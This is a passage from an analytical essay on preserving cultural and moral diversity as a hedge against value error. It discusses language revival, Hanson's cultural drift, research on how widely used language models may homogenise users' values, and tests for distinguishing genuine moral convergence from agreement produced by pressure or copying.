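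Hebrew is the most successful language revival. Jews had stopped using it in everyday speech by late antiquity, but they continued to read, write and pray in it. From the 1880s, settlers in Palestine who spoke many languages began raising children in Hebrew, partly because they needed a common language. Today about nine million people speak it, more than half of them as a first language. The revivers had much more than an archive to work from, since millions of people already knew some Hebrew and had a reason to use it.

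Squamish, an Indigenous language of western Canada, has been only partly revived so far. According to Bromham and colleagues' 2023 review, the Squamish Nation has more than 4,000 members but few remaining first-language speakers. About 10% of the community is learning the language at school or in adult classes. If some of these learners raise children in it, Squamish could gain new first-language speakers.

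Many linguists and communities therefore call languages without first-language speakers "sleeping" instead of extinct. The chance of recovery, d in the earlier calculation, was high for Hebrew and is close to zero for a language that nobody recorded. Raising d is also much easier while fluent speakers are alive to teach and correct mistakes.

### Where the analogy with values fails

A people can change its language without changing its morality, or the reverse. Most Irish Catholics switched to English and remained Catholic, and the Philadelphia Quakers turned against slavery without changing their language. Hebrew was revived without the ancient laws that had permitted slavery. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* (Zhang and Mace, 2021) gives many cases in which language, ancestry and customs changed separately. The loss of 1,500 languages would therefore mean the loss of fewer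 than 1,500 value systems, possibly far fewer.

Moral ideas are also easier to rediscover than languages. The link between most words and their meanings is arbitrary, so nobody will reinvent Etruscan by reasoning. But people who have never heard of the Golden Rule can arrive at it, because there are reasons for it. The loss of languages is a better guide to the loss of moral practices, such as a way of settling disputes without police, because people learn these by growing up among others who practice them.

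Speakers sometimes have good reasons to give up a language, such as wanting to marry someone from elsewhere or help their children find work. Zhang and Mace point out that an old way of life can become a disadvantage when its surroundings change. Among the Agta hunter-gatherers of Casiguran, in the Philippines, a third of women of childbearing age married outsiders and another third left to find paid work, which contributed to the end of most Agta communities there. But these women made their choices after settlers had cleared forests, seized land and killed people, so their leaving doesn't show they would have rejected Agta life in better conditions.

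People may also abandon a value system because they discover that it is wrong, as with the values used to defend slavery. A language can't be wrong in this way, so losing one is never this kind of progress.

The precedent still supports several parts of the case for hedging. Variety can disappear within a few generations in peacetime, through ordinary decisions about marriage, work and where to live. The early sign is that children stop learning the language, which can happen while the community is still growing. Waiting until a lost view is needed may be too late, because the people who could have taught it may have died and left few records. Contact between neighbouring languages seems to do little harm, so the precedent does not support isolating a community to preserve it. Funding teaching in the community's own language looks more useful, though Bromham and colleagues found that legal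 recognition was not enough without real commitment to such teaching.

### Hanson's cultural drift

Robin Hanson thinks the loss of cultural variety has already damaged humanity's main way of correcting its mistakes. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultures improve through natural selection, because people copy each other's behaviour and groups with harmful norms die out or lose ground to their neighbours. This works only if there are enough different cultures, and if selection among them is strong compared with how fast their surroundings and norms change.

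Hanson argues that three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, all reluctant to change. War, famine and disease were common, so a culture that adopted harmful norms soon gave way to another. In his account, these peasant cultures then became a few hundred national ones, and finally a single culture shared by the world's elites. Meanwhile, wealth and peace weakened selection, the world economy began doubling in under twenty years, and activists won admiration for changing norms in ways that had little to do with survival. Harmful norms can therefore spread everywhere and stay uncorrected, a process Hanson calls cultural drift.

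He accepts that technology and business practices are improving at record rates, because one firm can try something new without everyone else's agreement. He worries about norms that people enforce on each other, and his main example is falling fertility. He expects world population and the economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups that double every twenty years could then take over, since each would be about 33,000 times larger after three centuries.

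Some evidence supports his picture of the past. Zhang and Mace cite an estimate that 10% of clans in New Guinea's farming societies died out every 25 years, or about a third in a century. Survivors of a defeated clan often joined the winners, so a clan could disappear without most of its members dying.

Hanson's account of the present is less secure. National averages in the World Values Survey have been moving apart, although they are weak evidence about elites. He also writes that cultures hardly ever die any more, while Zhang and Mace describe cultural extinction as accelerating. He could reply that people now abandon small cultures to copy high-status ones, and that what counts as high status is drifting. Selection would then still be strong, but it would favour prestige over survival.

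A critic in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If modern liberal culture has too few children and the Amish replace it, selection is working just as Hanson says it should. Hanson answers that people who value things about their culture should want to prevent its replacement, as Romans who liked theirs should have wanted to resist Christian culture. He adds that the fall of a culture this widespread would do damage almost everywhere. This is a reasonable answer, but it treats drift as a threat to our current values, which may themselves be mistaken.

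Selection is also not the only way to correct errors. Scientists can drop a false theory without their society collapsing, and people can change a moral norm because they hear a good argument or listen to those it harms. Slavery is a hard case for Hanson. Severe selection among many different cultures had not removed it, and slaveholding societies had often won. An activist movement then helped end it, though not by argument alone.

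A culture's survival does not show that its moral views were better than those of cultures that disappeared. Zhang and Mace report that nineteenth-century religious communes with demanding rules tended to outlast secular ones with less demanding rules, and that Islamic sects expecting an imminent apocalypse tended to die out sooner. A culture can spread by having more children, fighting well or absorbing its captives, and a better one can disappear because it does none of these things.

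Hanson's argument gives only partial support to preserving diversity as a hedge against value error. If he is right, a world with one elite culture has few alternatives left when its norms fail, which is a reason to preserve more cultures. But he wants variety so that selection can act on it, and he admits that reviving poverty, war and disease to strengthen selection would do severe harm. Someone hedging against value error would want to protect small communities from those pressures, because a community that dies out might have had better values.

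## How shared AI models narrow values

In Hanson's account, the world's elites came to share one culture by copying each other. Researchers told USC Dornsife that billions of people now use the same handful of chatbots, so the large language models (LLMs) behind them could spread the same values among people who never meet. This would weaken the hedge only if the chatbots express similar values and people adopt them. There is good evidence that many models give similar answers, but much less evidence that their users' values are becoming alike.

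### From training text to majority answers

Competing companies train their LLMs on much of the same text. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, points out that this text already under-represents or misrepresents minorities. If opponents of arranged marriage wrote 95% of the English text about it, every company that trained on that text would start with the same imbalance. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, suggest that shared data may explain why different companies' models give such similar answers, but outsiders can't check because companies keep their training details secret.

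Alignment training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves, can remove more variety. Usually, human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a second AI model that scores answers by predicting which ones raters would prefer. They then train the LLM to produce high-scoring answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) shows that this can erase a minority view even if the reward model is perfect. If 51% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A gets a slightly higher score, and an LLM trained only to maximise its score will give A every time.

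Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from how the LLM behaved before this stage. The mix of answers that best balances the score against the penalty is

P(A)/P(B) = [P₀(A)/P₀(B)] × (a/b)^(1/β)

Here P₀ is the chance of each answer before this stage, a and b are the shares of raters who prefer A and B, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the two answers start out equally likely and raters prefer A by 60% to 40%. With β at 1, the LLM gives A 60% of the time, which matches the raters. With β at 0.1 it gives A 98% of the time, and with β at 0.05 more than 99.9% of the time. The penalty also preserves any earlier bias. If the LLM gave A 90% of the time before this stage, it gives A 93% of the time afterward, even with β at 1.

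Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. They cite Santurkar and colleagues, who found that LLMs often assign more than 99% of the probability to the dominant opinion. This can be an advantage for factual questions. If 40% of raters name the wrong capital of Australia, a chatbot should not give their answer 40% of the time. But it is a problem for moral questions on which the majority may be mistaken.

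Developers can also lose minority views earlier, when they combine raters' labels by majority vote. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested three classifiers on posts whose raters disagreed about how hateful or offensive the posts were. All three, including one that learned from each rater separately, matched the majority's label about 70% of the time. This effect is much weaker than preference collapse, because if three raters split two to one, a classifier that copied one of them at random would match the majority 67% of the time.

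Each model's habits then have a larger effect because so many people use it. Suppose a million people face a dilemma on which they would otherwise split evenly, and a fifth of them do whatever a chatbot recommends. If it recommends the same option 91% of the time, that option's share rises from 50% to 58%. People who take advice from friends, priests and newspaper columnists may be just as easily led, but those advisers don't all recommend the same option.

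Text written by LLMs goes onto the web, where companies collect it to train the next models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models trained repeatedly on other models' output degrade, losing rare material first. Vanmassenhove, in *Losing our Tail, Again*, argues that machine translation could remove grammatical forms and cultural nuance from languages in this way.

Rare views can disappear when developers train new models on the output of old ones. Suppose 1% of a model's texts express some view, and a developer trains a new model on 100 texts from the old one. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 expresses the view, in which case later rounds can't bring it back. Real training sets are much larger, so the views at risk are far rarer than 1%. A developer who keeps the original human texts in every round can't lose a view entirely this way, but its share may still shrink.

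People who talk with chatbots and read their output may start to speak in a more limited way, according to Schneier on Security's *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* (2026). It cites a University of Coruña study which found that machine-generated language has a narrower vocabulary and range of sentence lengths than human speech.

### When systems share their mistakes

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same system, or on systems built from the same parts, and so make the same mistakes. In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled employers ranking job applicants and proved that employers can make worse hires overall if they all adopt one algorithm, even when it ranks applicants more accurately than any of them could alone.

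Suppose two employers hire one after the other. If both use the same ranking, the second hires the next applicant on a list with the same mistakes. If the second employer makes its own ranking, it may find a good applicant whom the first overlooked.

If two chatbots learned the same moral mistake from the same training text, someone who asks the first for advice won't be corrected by asking the second. The two count as only one independent source, as do communities that descend from one tradition. Testing a chatbot on its own can't show whether others make the same mistakes.

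LLMs share many factual mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random mistakes would match a third of the time. Disputed moral questions have no agreed answer key, so researchers can't run the same test on them and have instead compared models' answers with each other and with people's.

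### How alike the models are

The most direct evidence comes from asking LLMs for advice. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 everyday scenarios with two opposing actions, such as trying or refusing to see the point of view of someone who has upset you. They had ten people choose between the actions in each scenario, then asked 25 LLMs for advice, instructing them to commit to one of the two.

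On questions that divided people evenly, an LLM asked the same question 20 times gave its more common answer over 91% of the time on average. Agreement was still over 83% when the researchers took one answer from each of ten models from different families, so developers wanting each chatbot to be consistent may not be the only reason. Ten coin tosses would show about 62% agreement on average, because they usually don't split five and five. An 83 to 17 split has a Simpson effective number (defined earlier) of about 1.4, compared with 2 for an even split.

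When at least eight of the ten human raters agreed, some of the most capable LLMs still recommended the opposite in 15% to 20% of cases. Many models shared some of these departures, such as encouraging people to express their emotions when most raters favoured composure. Taubenfeld and colleagues don't claim that a chatbot should recommend each option as often as people choose it. The human majority could also be wrong. But if the models are wrong about composure, a user who switches to another model may get the same bad advice.

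Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 242 questions from the World Values Survey to 106 LLMs, each in 625 imagined situations. They converted the LLMs' answers, and those of about 95,000 human respondents, into scores on Schwartz's ten values. Most of the LLMs were further from their nearest country than the two most distant countries were from each other (0.484). About 92% of the gap between LLMs and humans came from a difference in average values rather than in spread.

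The same study also found that 11 of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than any national population. But a country's variation comes from differences between people, while a model's comes from putting the same questions to it in different situations. One person who answered the survey repeatedly would probably also vary less than a whole country. For hedging against value error, it matters more whether the models differ from each other.

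The results on this point are less worrying than the headline finding. A separate measure, the size of each model's cloud of answers on a two-dimensional map, ranged from 0.064 for the small model GLM-4-9B to 0.480 for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' average values also differed widely. One small Hunyuan model was 0.410 from the human average and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505, so the two must be at least 1.09 apart, about twice the average distance between people in the same data. Zhang and colleagues describe the advanced models as sharing a narrow core of values, but at least these two differ substantially from each other as well as from the human average.

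The models still clustered considerably. Zhang and colleagues sorted the human respondents into five types. Nine of the twelve models they list as closed-source were nearest to the rarest type, which makes up about 10% of people and scores highest on stimulation, power and self-direction. Six of the nine came from OpenAI, so counting models overstates how many developers independently arrived at the same values. The questions were mostly in English, and the models might have differed more in other languages.

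The same research supports part of the account of alignment training. Zhang and colleagues mapped the answers of three models (Bloom-7B, Llama2-7B and Llama3.1-8B) with and without instruction tuning, a common form of alignment training, and each tuned version gave a narrower range of answers. But tuning moved Qwen models almost straight towards the human average and earlier Llama models in a quite different direction. Alignment training can therefore narrow each model's answers without making different companies' models alike.

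### Metaphors for time

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues gave LLMs 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times each, and used a standard program to score how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Between different models, the average was 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen family produced the same one, word for word.

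In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). Rivers appeared in about 80% of the answers, but the rest included pickpockets, glaciers, calligraphers and many other images, and weavers were only the fourth most common. Time also produced some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried.

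Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection is that Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with a baseline of answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked only at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs still scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. But neither team collected human answers to the same requests. People might also compare time to a river, so these results don't show how much less varied the models are than people. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers.

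*Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2025), a University of Copenhagen study, counted the distinct factual claims that 27 models made about topics connected with 12 countries. Nearly all the models gave a narrower range of claims than a basic web search. Newer models tended to give a wider range than older ones, so the narrowing won't necessarily get worse with each generation.

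### What AI does to people's writing

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026) examined more than 880,000 texts. The researchers tracked Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 onwards, and measured how much the complexity of the writing varied each month. The variation declined in all three after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the stories and abstracts, months with more AI-written text tended to be followed by months with less variation. This link was not significant in the news articles, and the variation among abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT's release.

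News reports repeat a figure from a separate experiment, a 21% to 50% fall in the variance of writing complexity. The researchers asked three models that are now old, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro, to polish texts people had written before ChatGPT. Most combinations of model and instruction reduced the variance, but it rose by about 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. The rewrites largely preserved the original meaning, with 87% scoring above 0.95 for similarity of meaning.

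The rewriting made authors' moral values harder to infer from their texts. The researchers trained classifiers to infer these values, and the classifiers scored 0.640 on the original texts and 0.578 on the rewritten ones. Guessing would score 0.521, so about half of their advantage over guessing disappeared. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), rewriting weakened the link between words about friends and valuing loyalty, while the link between religious words and valuing purity remained. Rewritten texts also made authors look more concerned with morality than they were, and made Republicans look like Democrats.

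The editing did not change these writers' values, since a machine did it years after they wrote the texts. But it could weaken the hedge by making dissenters harder to find. A Republican whose letters all sound like a Democrat's still holds a different view, but readers may not notice.

In another experiment, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) gave Indian and American participants AI autocomplete suggestions as they wrote. They found that the suggestions shifted the Indians' writing towards American habits, rather than shifting both groups towards a midpoint. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 19 studies of whether AI makes people's work more alike and found only a small effect.

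### A shift in values without convergence

Very few studies measure people's values before and after they use a chatbot. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) did this with 200 American adults. Each participant advised three strangers whose dilemmas set personal interests against obligations to others. One stranger had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but his partner liked the city where they lived. Another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship, wanted to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation.

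Participants worked on the first and third dilemmas without AI. For the second, 150 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 per chatbot), and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written passage about it. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. After each dilemma, participants wrote their advice and then rated how much they resembled short descriptions of people with different values.

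After talking to a chatbot, people gave more weight to personal goals relative to social ones. Compared with a group that read a passage, the shift was 0.51 standard deviations for ChatGPT, 0.46 for Claude and 0.37 for Gemini. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement (achievement and power), while ratings of concern for others hardly changed. By the third dilemma, the difference between the groups had nearly disappeared. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the effect may come from extra time spent thinking.

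Rahman and colleagues then checked whether people who used chatbots became more like each other. They detected no convergence in how chatbot users ranked their values, but by the third dilemma these users differed less from each other in how strongly they favoured some values over others. The advice chatbot users wrote during the second task repeated words and ideas from their own conversations, but it was no more alike across people than the reading group's advice. With 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest convergence.

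People's values can all shift in one direction without becoming more alike, just as forecasters who all raise their guesses by the same amount stay equally far apart. An effective number based on the distances between people would not change. But if the shift is a mistake, everyone has made it. Someone monitoring a society's values for monoculture should therefore track the average as well as the spread.

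Together with Sourati and colleagues' results, this shows that the similarity of people's texts is a poor guide to the similarity of their values. The polished texts became more alike while their writers' values stayed the same, whereas Rahman and colleagues' participants shifted their values together but gave advice that stayed just as varied. Most research on homogenization measures texts because they are easy to collect, so it could raise false alarms about values and miss real changes in them.

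The direction of the shift roughly matches what chatbots recommend. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit and had them choose between two options. All three consistently favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. The match isn't exact, because achievement and power rose most among Rahman and colleagues' participants, and Chen and colleagues treat achievement as a separate category from exploration and growth.

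A shift that fades before the next task is a much smaller threat than a permanent one, but it may still affect what someone decides during the conversation. Rahman and colleagues leave open whether the shift would accumulate or wear off in people who use a chatbot every day. Their participants were advising strangers, and people who ask about their own marriage or job may talk for longer and be more affected.

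### The feedback loop

A temporary influence could have lasting effects if people and models keep learning from each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) studies this with a mathematical model, simulations and records of real conversations. It uses "lock-in" to mean a population becoming confident in false beliefs, a narrower sense than the one used so far. In its model, lock-in occurs when a feedback loop between people and LLMs is combined with people's excessive trust in the LLMs' output.

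A simplified version shows how the two combine. Suppose everyone is 60% confident in some false moral claim, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. An LLM trained on their writing repeats their view. They treat its answer as independent evidence, as strong as their own, so they square the odds to 2.25 to 1, or 69% confidence. The next LLM is trained on the writing of this more confident population, and people square the odds again. After four rounds they are 99.8% confident, although nobody has learned anything new. If they had recognised that the LLMs were only repeating their own views and ignored the answers, they would have stayed at 60%.

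In the paper's simulations, diversity fell before lock-in was complete, so a decline in diversity could serve as an early warning. In the conversation records, which came from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between people and chatbots, the variety of concepts fell somewhat around the release of new model versions. The paper counts this as partial support for its hypothesis. "Partial" is fair, because people may also have started using the new versions for different tasks, which would change the concepts in the records without changing anyone's beliefs.

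Sceptics expect people to resist this narrowing because they like to be different from others. Language provides a good precedent. In the early 1960s, the linguist William Labov found that residents of Martha's Vineyard who resented the summer visitors exaggerated their local pronunciation. Countries' average values also moved apart between 1981 and 2022, despite decades of mass media. If sounding like a chatbot comes to seem lazy or low-status, people may work hard to avoid it.

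This may protect style better than values. Someone can avoid every phrase that sounds like AI and still take a chatbot's advice about whom to marry. Trying to avoid machine-like writing could even shrink people's vocabulary if they mostly drop words they associate with AI and don't invent new ones. People also have to notice an influence before they can resist it. Rahman and colleagues cite experiments in which people wrote with an AI assistant biased towards one side of a debate. Most did not notice that it had influenced them, and warnings did not reduce the effect.

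A minority view can survive even if only some people reason independently of AI models. Suppose 51% of people favour one side of a moral question, and each year a fifth of the population adopts whatever a chatbot recommends, which is always the majority's view. After ten years, the minority has fallen from 49% to about 5%. Now suppose that each year another fifth ignores the chatbot and thinks the question through again, splitting 51 to 49 as before. The minority then levels off at about 24%. But the people who rethink the question can only keep splitting 51 to 49 if they still have access to the arguments for both sides.

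## Telling harmful sameness from real moral agreement

A minority view may also shrink because it is wrong. If people can learn about morality, some value systems ought to lose all their followers, and a policy of preserving all of them would preserve the defence of slavery. But a society that stops caring about a view as soon as most people have dropped it has no hedge against the majority being wrong. Somebody has to judge, case by case, whether people came to agree because the reasons were good, which is moral convergence, or because they had heard the same things and felt the same pressure.

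### When agreement is evidence

Suppose ten communities consider the same yes-or-no moral question, each has a 60% chance of answering correctly, and all ten answer yes. Each community is 1.5 times as likely to say yes if yes is correct as if it is not (0.6 divided by 0.4). If they judged independently, their agreement multiplies the odds that yes is correct by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. Someone who started out 10% sure should now be 86% sure. If nine of the communities copied the tenth, their agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the same person should be 14% sure.

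The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 relies on the same reasoning. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that real groups fall short because voters who never meet can still share evidence, a language and concepts, and so make the same mistakes.

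Shared conditions can weaken agreement as evidence more than copying does. Suppose that on four questions out of five, each community has a 70% chance of being right. On the fifth, something misleads them all (perhaps they all live off slave labour), and the chance falls to 20%. Each is still right 60% of the time overall. But if all ten agree, the odds that their answer is right rise by a factor of only 1.05, because the shared error makes them unanimously wrong almost as often as they are unanimously right. With twenty communities, unanimity would count against the answer.

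Nearly every country's acceptance of a norm is weaker evidence of real moral agreement than it seems, because countries may not have come to accept it independently. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) point out that nations share borders and ancestry, so studies that treat them as independent produce too many false positives.

### Five checks on a case

Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that we should infer knowledge from a consensus only when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He looks for shared standards of evidence, several lines of evidence that seem to agree, and social diversity among the people who agree. Moral disputes rarely meet the condition about shared standards. As Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, explains, scientists who disagree can usually name an experiment that would settle the matter, while in ethics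 people also disagree about how much a thought experiment or an analogy proves. Someone judging a moral consensus therefore has to rely more on how it came about, and can ask:

1. Did the groups reach the view separately?
2. Would the reasons they give move someone with nothing at stake?
3. Does the view survive once pressure, subsidies or shared media have gone?
4. Do informed dissenters remain, and does anyone answer them?
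5. Do the people who bear the cost agree?

Researchers can check whether groups reached a moral view separately by looking at who taught, conquered or traded with whom. This check can miss a common cause. Two peoples who never met may both admire conquest, because groups that admired it tended to outlast their neighbours. It can also wrongly discount views that spread by copying, since good ideas spread that way too. Most people who believe the Earth is 4.5 billion years old are rightly trusting experts.

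The reasons people give may not be what moved them. Hassan notes that audiences are swayed by oratory and even by a speaker's looks. Presenting the argument alone to outsiders helps, but they may share the audience's prejudices, or may judge by standards so different that a good argument seems worthless to them, as Gaus's atheist and evangelical do.

Pressure is easier to trace than motive, but its effects can last after it ends. In 1890 the Mormon Church was under heavy pressure from the US government to give up polygamy, and its president announced a revelation against it. Forethought notes that most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Hassan gives the older example of Islamic states that taxed non-Muslims. The tax gave people a financial reason to convert, but the converts' descendants simply believed. So a view that survives without pressure may still exist because of earlier pressure.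 It is more informative when a view collapses once people can safely abandon it, because they probably never held it for good reasons.

Silence is also poor evidence of agreement. In the psychologist Muzafer Sherif's 1936 experiment, people who watched a spot of light in a dark room saw it move in very different ways, but their reports converged when they had to describe the movement in front of a group. Experts sometimes hide disagreement deliberately. Miller describes a 1956 report on atomic radiation in which leading American geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject. Secret ballots and private interviews can uncover some of these differences.

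When dissenters do speak, it is safer to ask whether anyone has answered their arguments than whether they have an interest in the outcome. Vridar's *how to recognize a trustworthy consensus* (2025) gives outsiders three signs of a consensus they can trust: nobody was forced into it, the people who share it are many and varied, and the dissenters are so alike that their bias is obvious. The last sign is dangerous in ethics because a planter could have used it to dismiss every enslaved person who objected to slavery.

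Asking those who bear the burden is the most important check for catching oppression, but some of them can't or won't speak up. Chickens can't object to factory farming, and Forethought warns that people may one day design digital minds that never complain. The check also needs a rule about whose burdens count, because people who lose an unjust privilege bear a burden too.

### Slavery, foot-binding and small families

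The abolition of slavery had few separate origins. Brown found only one abolition movement in history, and Forethought counts British pressure among the reasons that many other countries gave up slavery. Resistance by enslaved people arose far more independently, since they rebelled in societies that had no contact with each other. But their rebellions are better evidence that people hate being slaves than that enslaved people thought all slavery was wrong. Many freed slaves in Rome, for example, bought slaves of their own.

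Abolition does well on the other checks. The Golden Rule argument persuaded people with nothing to gain, including hundreds of thousands of Britons who stopped buying slave-grown sugar in the 1790s. The change was fragile at first. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. But the Royal Navy stopped hunting slave ships long ago, and no recognised government has made slavery legal again, although forced labour continues and Islamic State openly enslaved Yazidis in 2014. Slavery's defenders had newspapers, pulpits and seats in Congress, so their case was heard. Slaveholders did object to the cost, and Parliament paid those in the British colonies £20 million, while the people they had enslaved got nothing. But the power slaveholders lost was over people who had never agreed to it. Slaveholders' books preserve their arguments, so a hedge against value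 error doesn't require anyone to keep holding slaves.

The long agreement on foot-binding turned out to be weak evidence that the practice was right. For about a thousand years, many Chinese mothers bound their young daughters' feet tightly enough to break the bones, but the practice ended within a generation. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie cites figures for Tinghsien, a rural district south of Beijing, where the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to zero in 1919.

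Mackie argues that parents bound their daughters' feet because other families wouldn't accept a bride with natural feet, so a family that stopped alone risked leaving its daughters unmarried. Reformers founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Once enough families had joined, a girl with natural feet could find a husband, and the old consensus collapsed, because it had depended on the pressure that families put on one another.

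The new consensus was not wholly independent either. Western missionaries started some of the societies, and many Chinese reformers were embarrassed by what foreigners thought. But Chinese writers had attacked foot-binding long before that, and Manchu and most Hakka women had never practised it. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates add an economic cause: girls who couldn't walk far would sit and spin, and factory-made cloth destroyed the value of their work. If so, the practice might have died out even if nobody had changed their mind about right and wrong. The agreement against it still looks sound. People with no stake in the matter can be convinced by the argument that it crippled girls for life when they were too young to refuse, and nobody revived the practice after the societies, the pledges and several governments had disappeared. The reform also hurt some older women,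 whom officials fined or shamed for feet that were already bound.

The growing preference for small families is harder to judge. It closely follows wealth. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, observes that rich societies have far fewer children than poor ones, even when rich people within a society have about as many as their poorer neighbours. Media also influence this preference. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), by the economists Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea, found that Brazilian women had fewer children once they could receive Globo, a television network whose soap operas mostly showed small families. So countries probably did not develop this preference independently.

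The trend towards small families survives the removal of legal pressure. China ended its one-child policy at the start of 2016, births rose for a year, and by 2023 they had fallen to about half the 2016 figure. But parents may have been responding to the price of housing and schooling rather than to their views about what makes a good life. Some informed people still dissent, and their disagreement hasn't been resolved. Total utilitarians, who think a world with more happy people is better, may see this trend as an enormous loss. Forethought calculates that if American women had gone on having at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people.

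The check on costs gives a mixed result. Women do most of the work of bearing and raising children, and many choose to have fewer children when they can, which is strong evidence in favour of the change. Wealth may have helped them act on good reasons they already had. But the people who would otherwise have been born can't be consulted. This is a case for keeping the alternative available, by leaving communities with large families free to continue and watching how their members fare, but not for pressing any woman to have children she doesn't want.

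### Whether liberal values spread because they are true

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks a much broader agreement passes the test. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he argues that societies have been moving for centuries towards liberal values, which he defines as the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Judicial torture, slavery and colonial empires lost their defenders over the same centuries.

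Huemer argues that biological evolution is too slow to explain these changes, since segregation laws in the American South ended in the 1960s without any gene for racism dying out. A separate cultural explanation for each change, such as industry making slavery unprofitable, would leave it a coincidence that so many changes fit one coherent outlook. He concludes that liberal values spread because they are correct and people can, with difficulty, see that they are. In each generation, a few people who are slightly less biased than the rest notice an error and persuade others, and the next reformers build on that progress. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but could not bring himself to include atheists, as later reformers did.

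If Huemer is right, a society can safely let many old views disappear. But his mechanism always depends on dissenters, because he thinks present values still contain mistakes. The most useful dissenters would be those slightly ahead of everyone else, whereas a hedge against an unknown error gives more weight to the least familiar outlooks.

Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) compares Huemer's argument to a claim about neckties. People in a dozen civilisations now wear them, but nobody infers that they are the objectively correct fashion. The comparison is a little unfair, because Huemer's evidence is that many different changes fit together. His critics reply that the changes were never independent. Campaigners against slavery, empire and the subjection of women borrowed each other's arguments, and powerful liberal countries pressed their values on others. Overcoming Bias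 finds that rising wealth fits the data better than moral learning does, and doubts that values have converged rather than just changed. Gaps between national averages have grown since 1981, which supports that doubt.

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, accepts the trend toward liberal values and explains it without moral truth. On his account, hunter-gatherers overthrew the bullies who ruled their bands and set up fairly equal societies. Farming brought hierarchy back. Most people dislike being abused, so since then they have pushed for better treatment whenever they could. As societies grew safer and richer, violence became more shocking and empathy came more easily. Self-interest and empathy would have produced liberal values whether or not those values were true, so Cofnas thinks the agreement supports neither side.

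This is a serious objection to Huemer's inference, but it proves less about particular cases than it may seem to. The main reason to think slavery wrong is that it ruined the lives of enslaved people, and the rest of the world learned this because they spoke up in their own interest. A process driven by victims' complaints should be fairly good at exposing wrongs whose victims can complain, but much worse at exposing others, such as the treatment of the more than 70 billion animals that, by Forethought's figure, people slaughter in factory farms each year. If Cofnas is right, a variety of moral views needs to last longest on questions about animals, future people and digital minds, where present agreement is weak evidence.

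The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that moral progress depends on living conditions. As Cofnas summarises their theory, people evolved to confine their moral concern to their own group when outsiders seem to bring disease, violence or competition for scarce resources, and to extend it when life is safer. Cofnas objects that this can't explain the oppression of women, whom men never regarded as a dangerous outside group. But if the theory is even partly right, a war or an epidemic can reverse moral progress. A society would then have reason to keep a variety of communities even after they all agreed, in case some of them held on to the better view through hard times.

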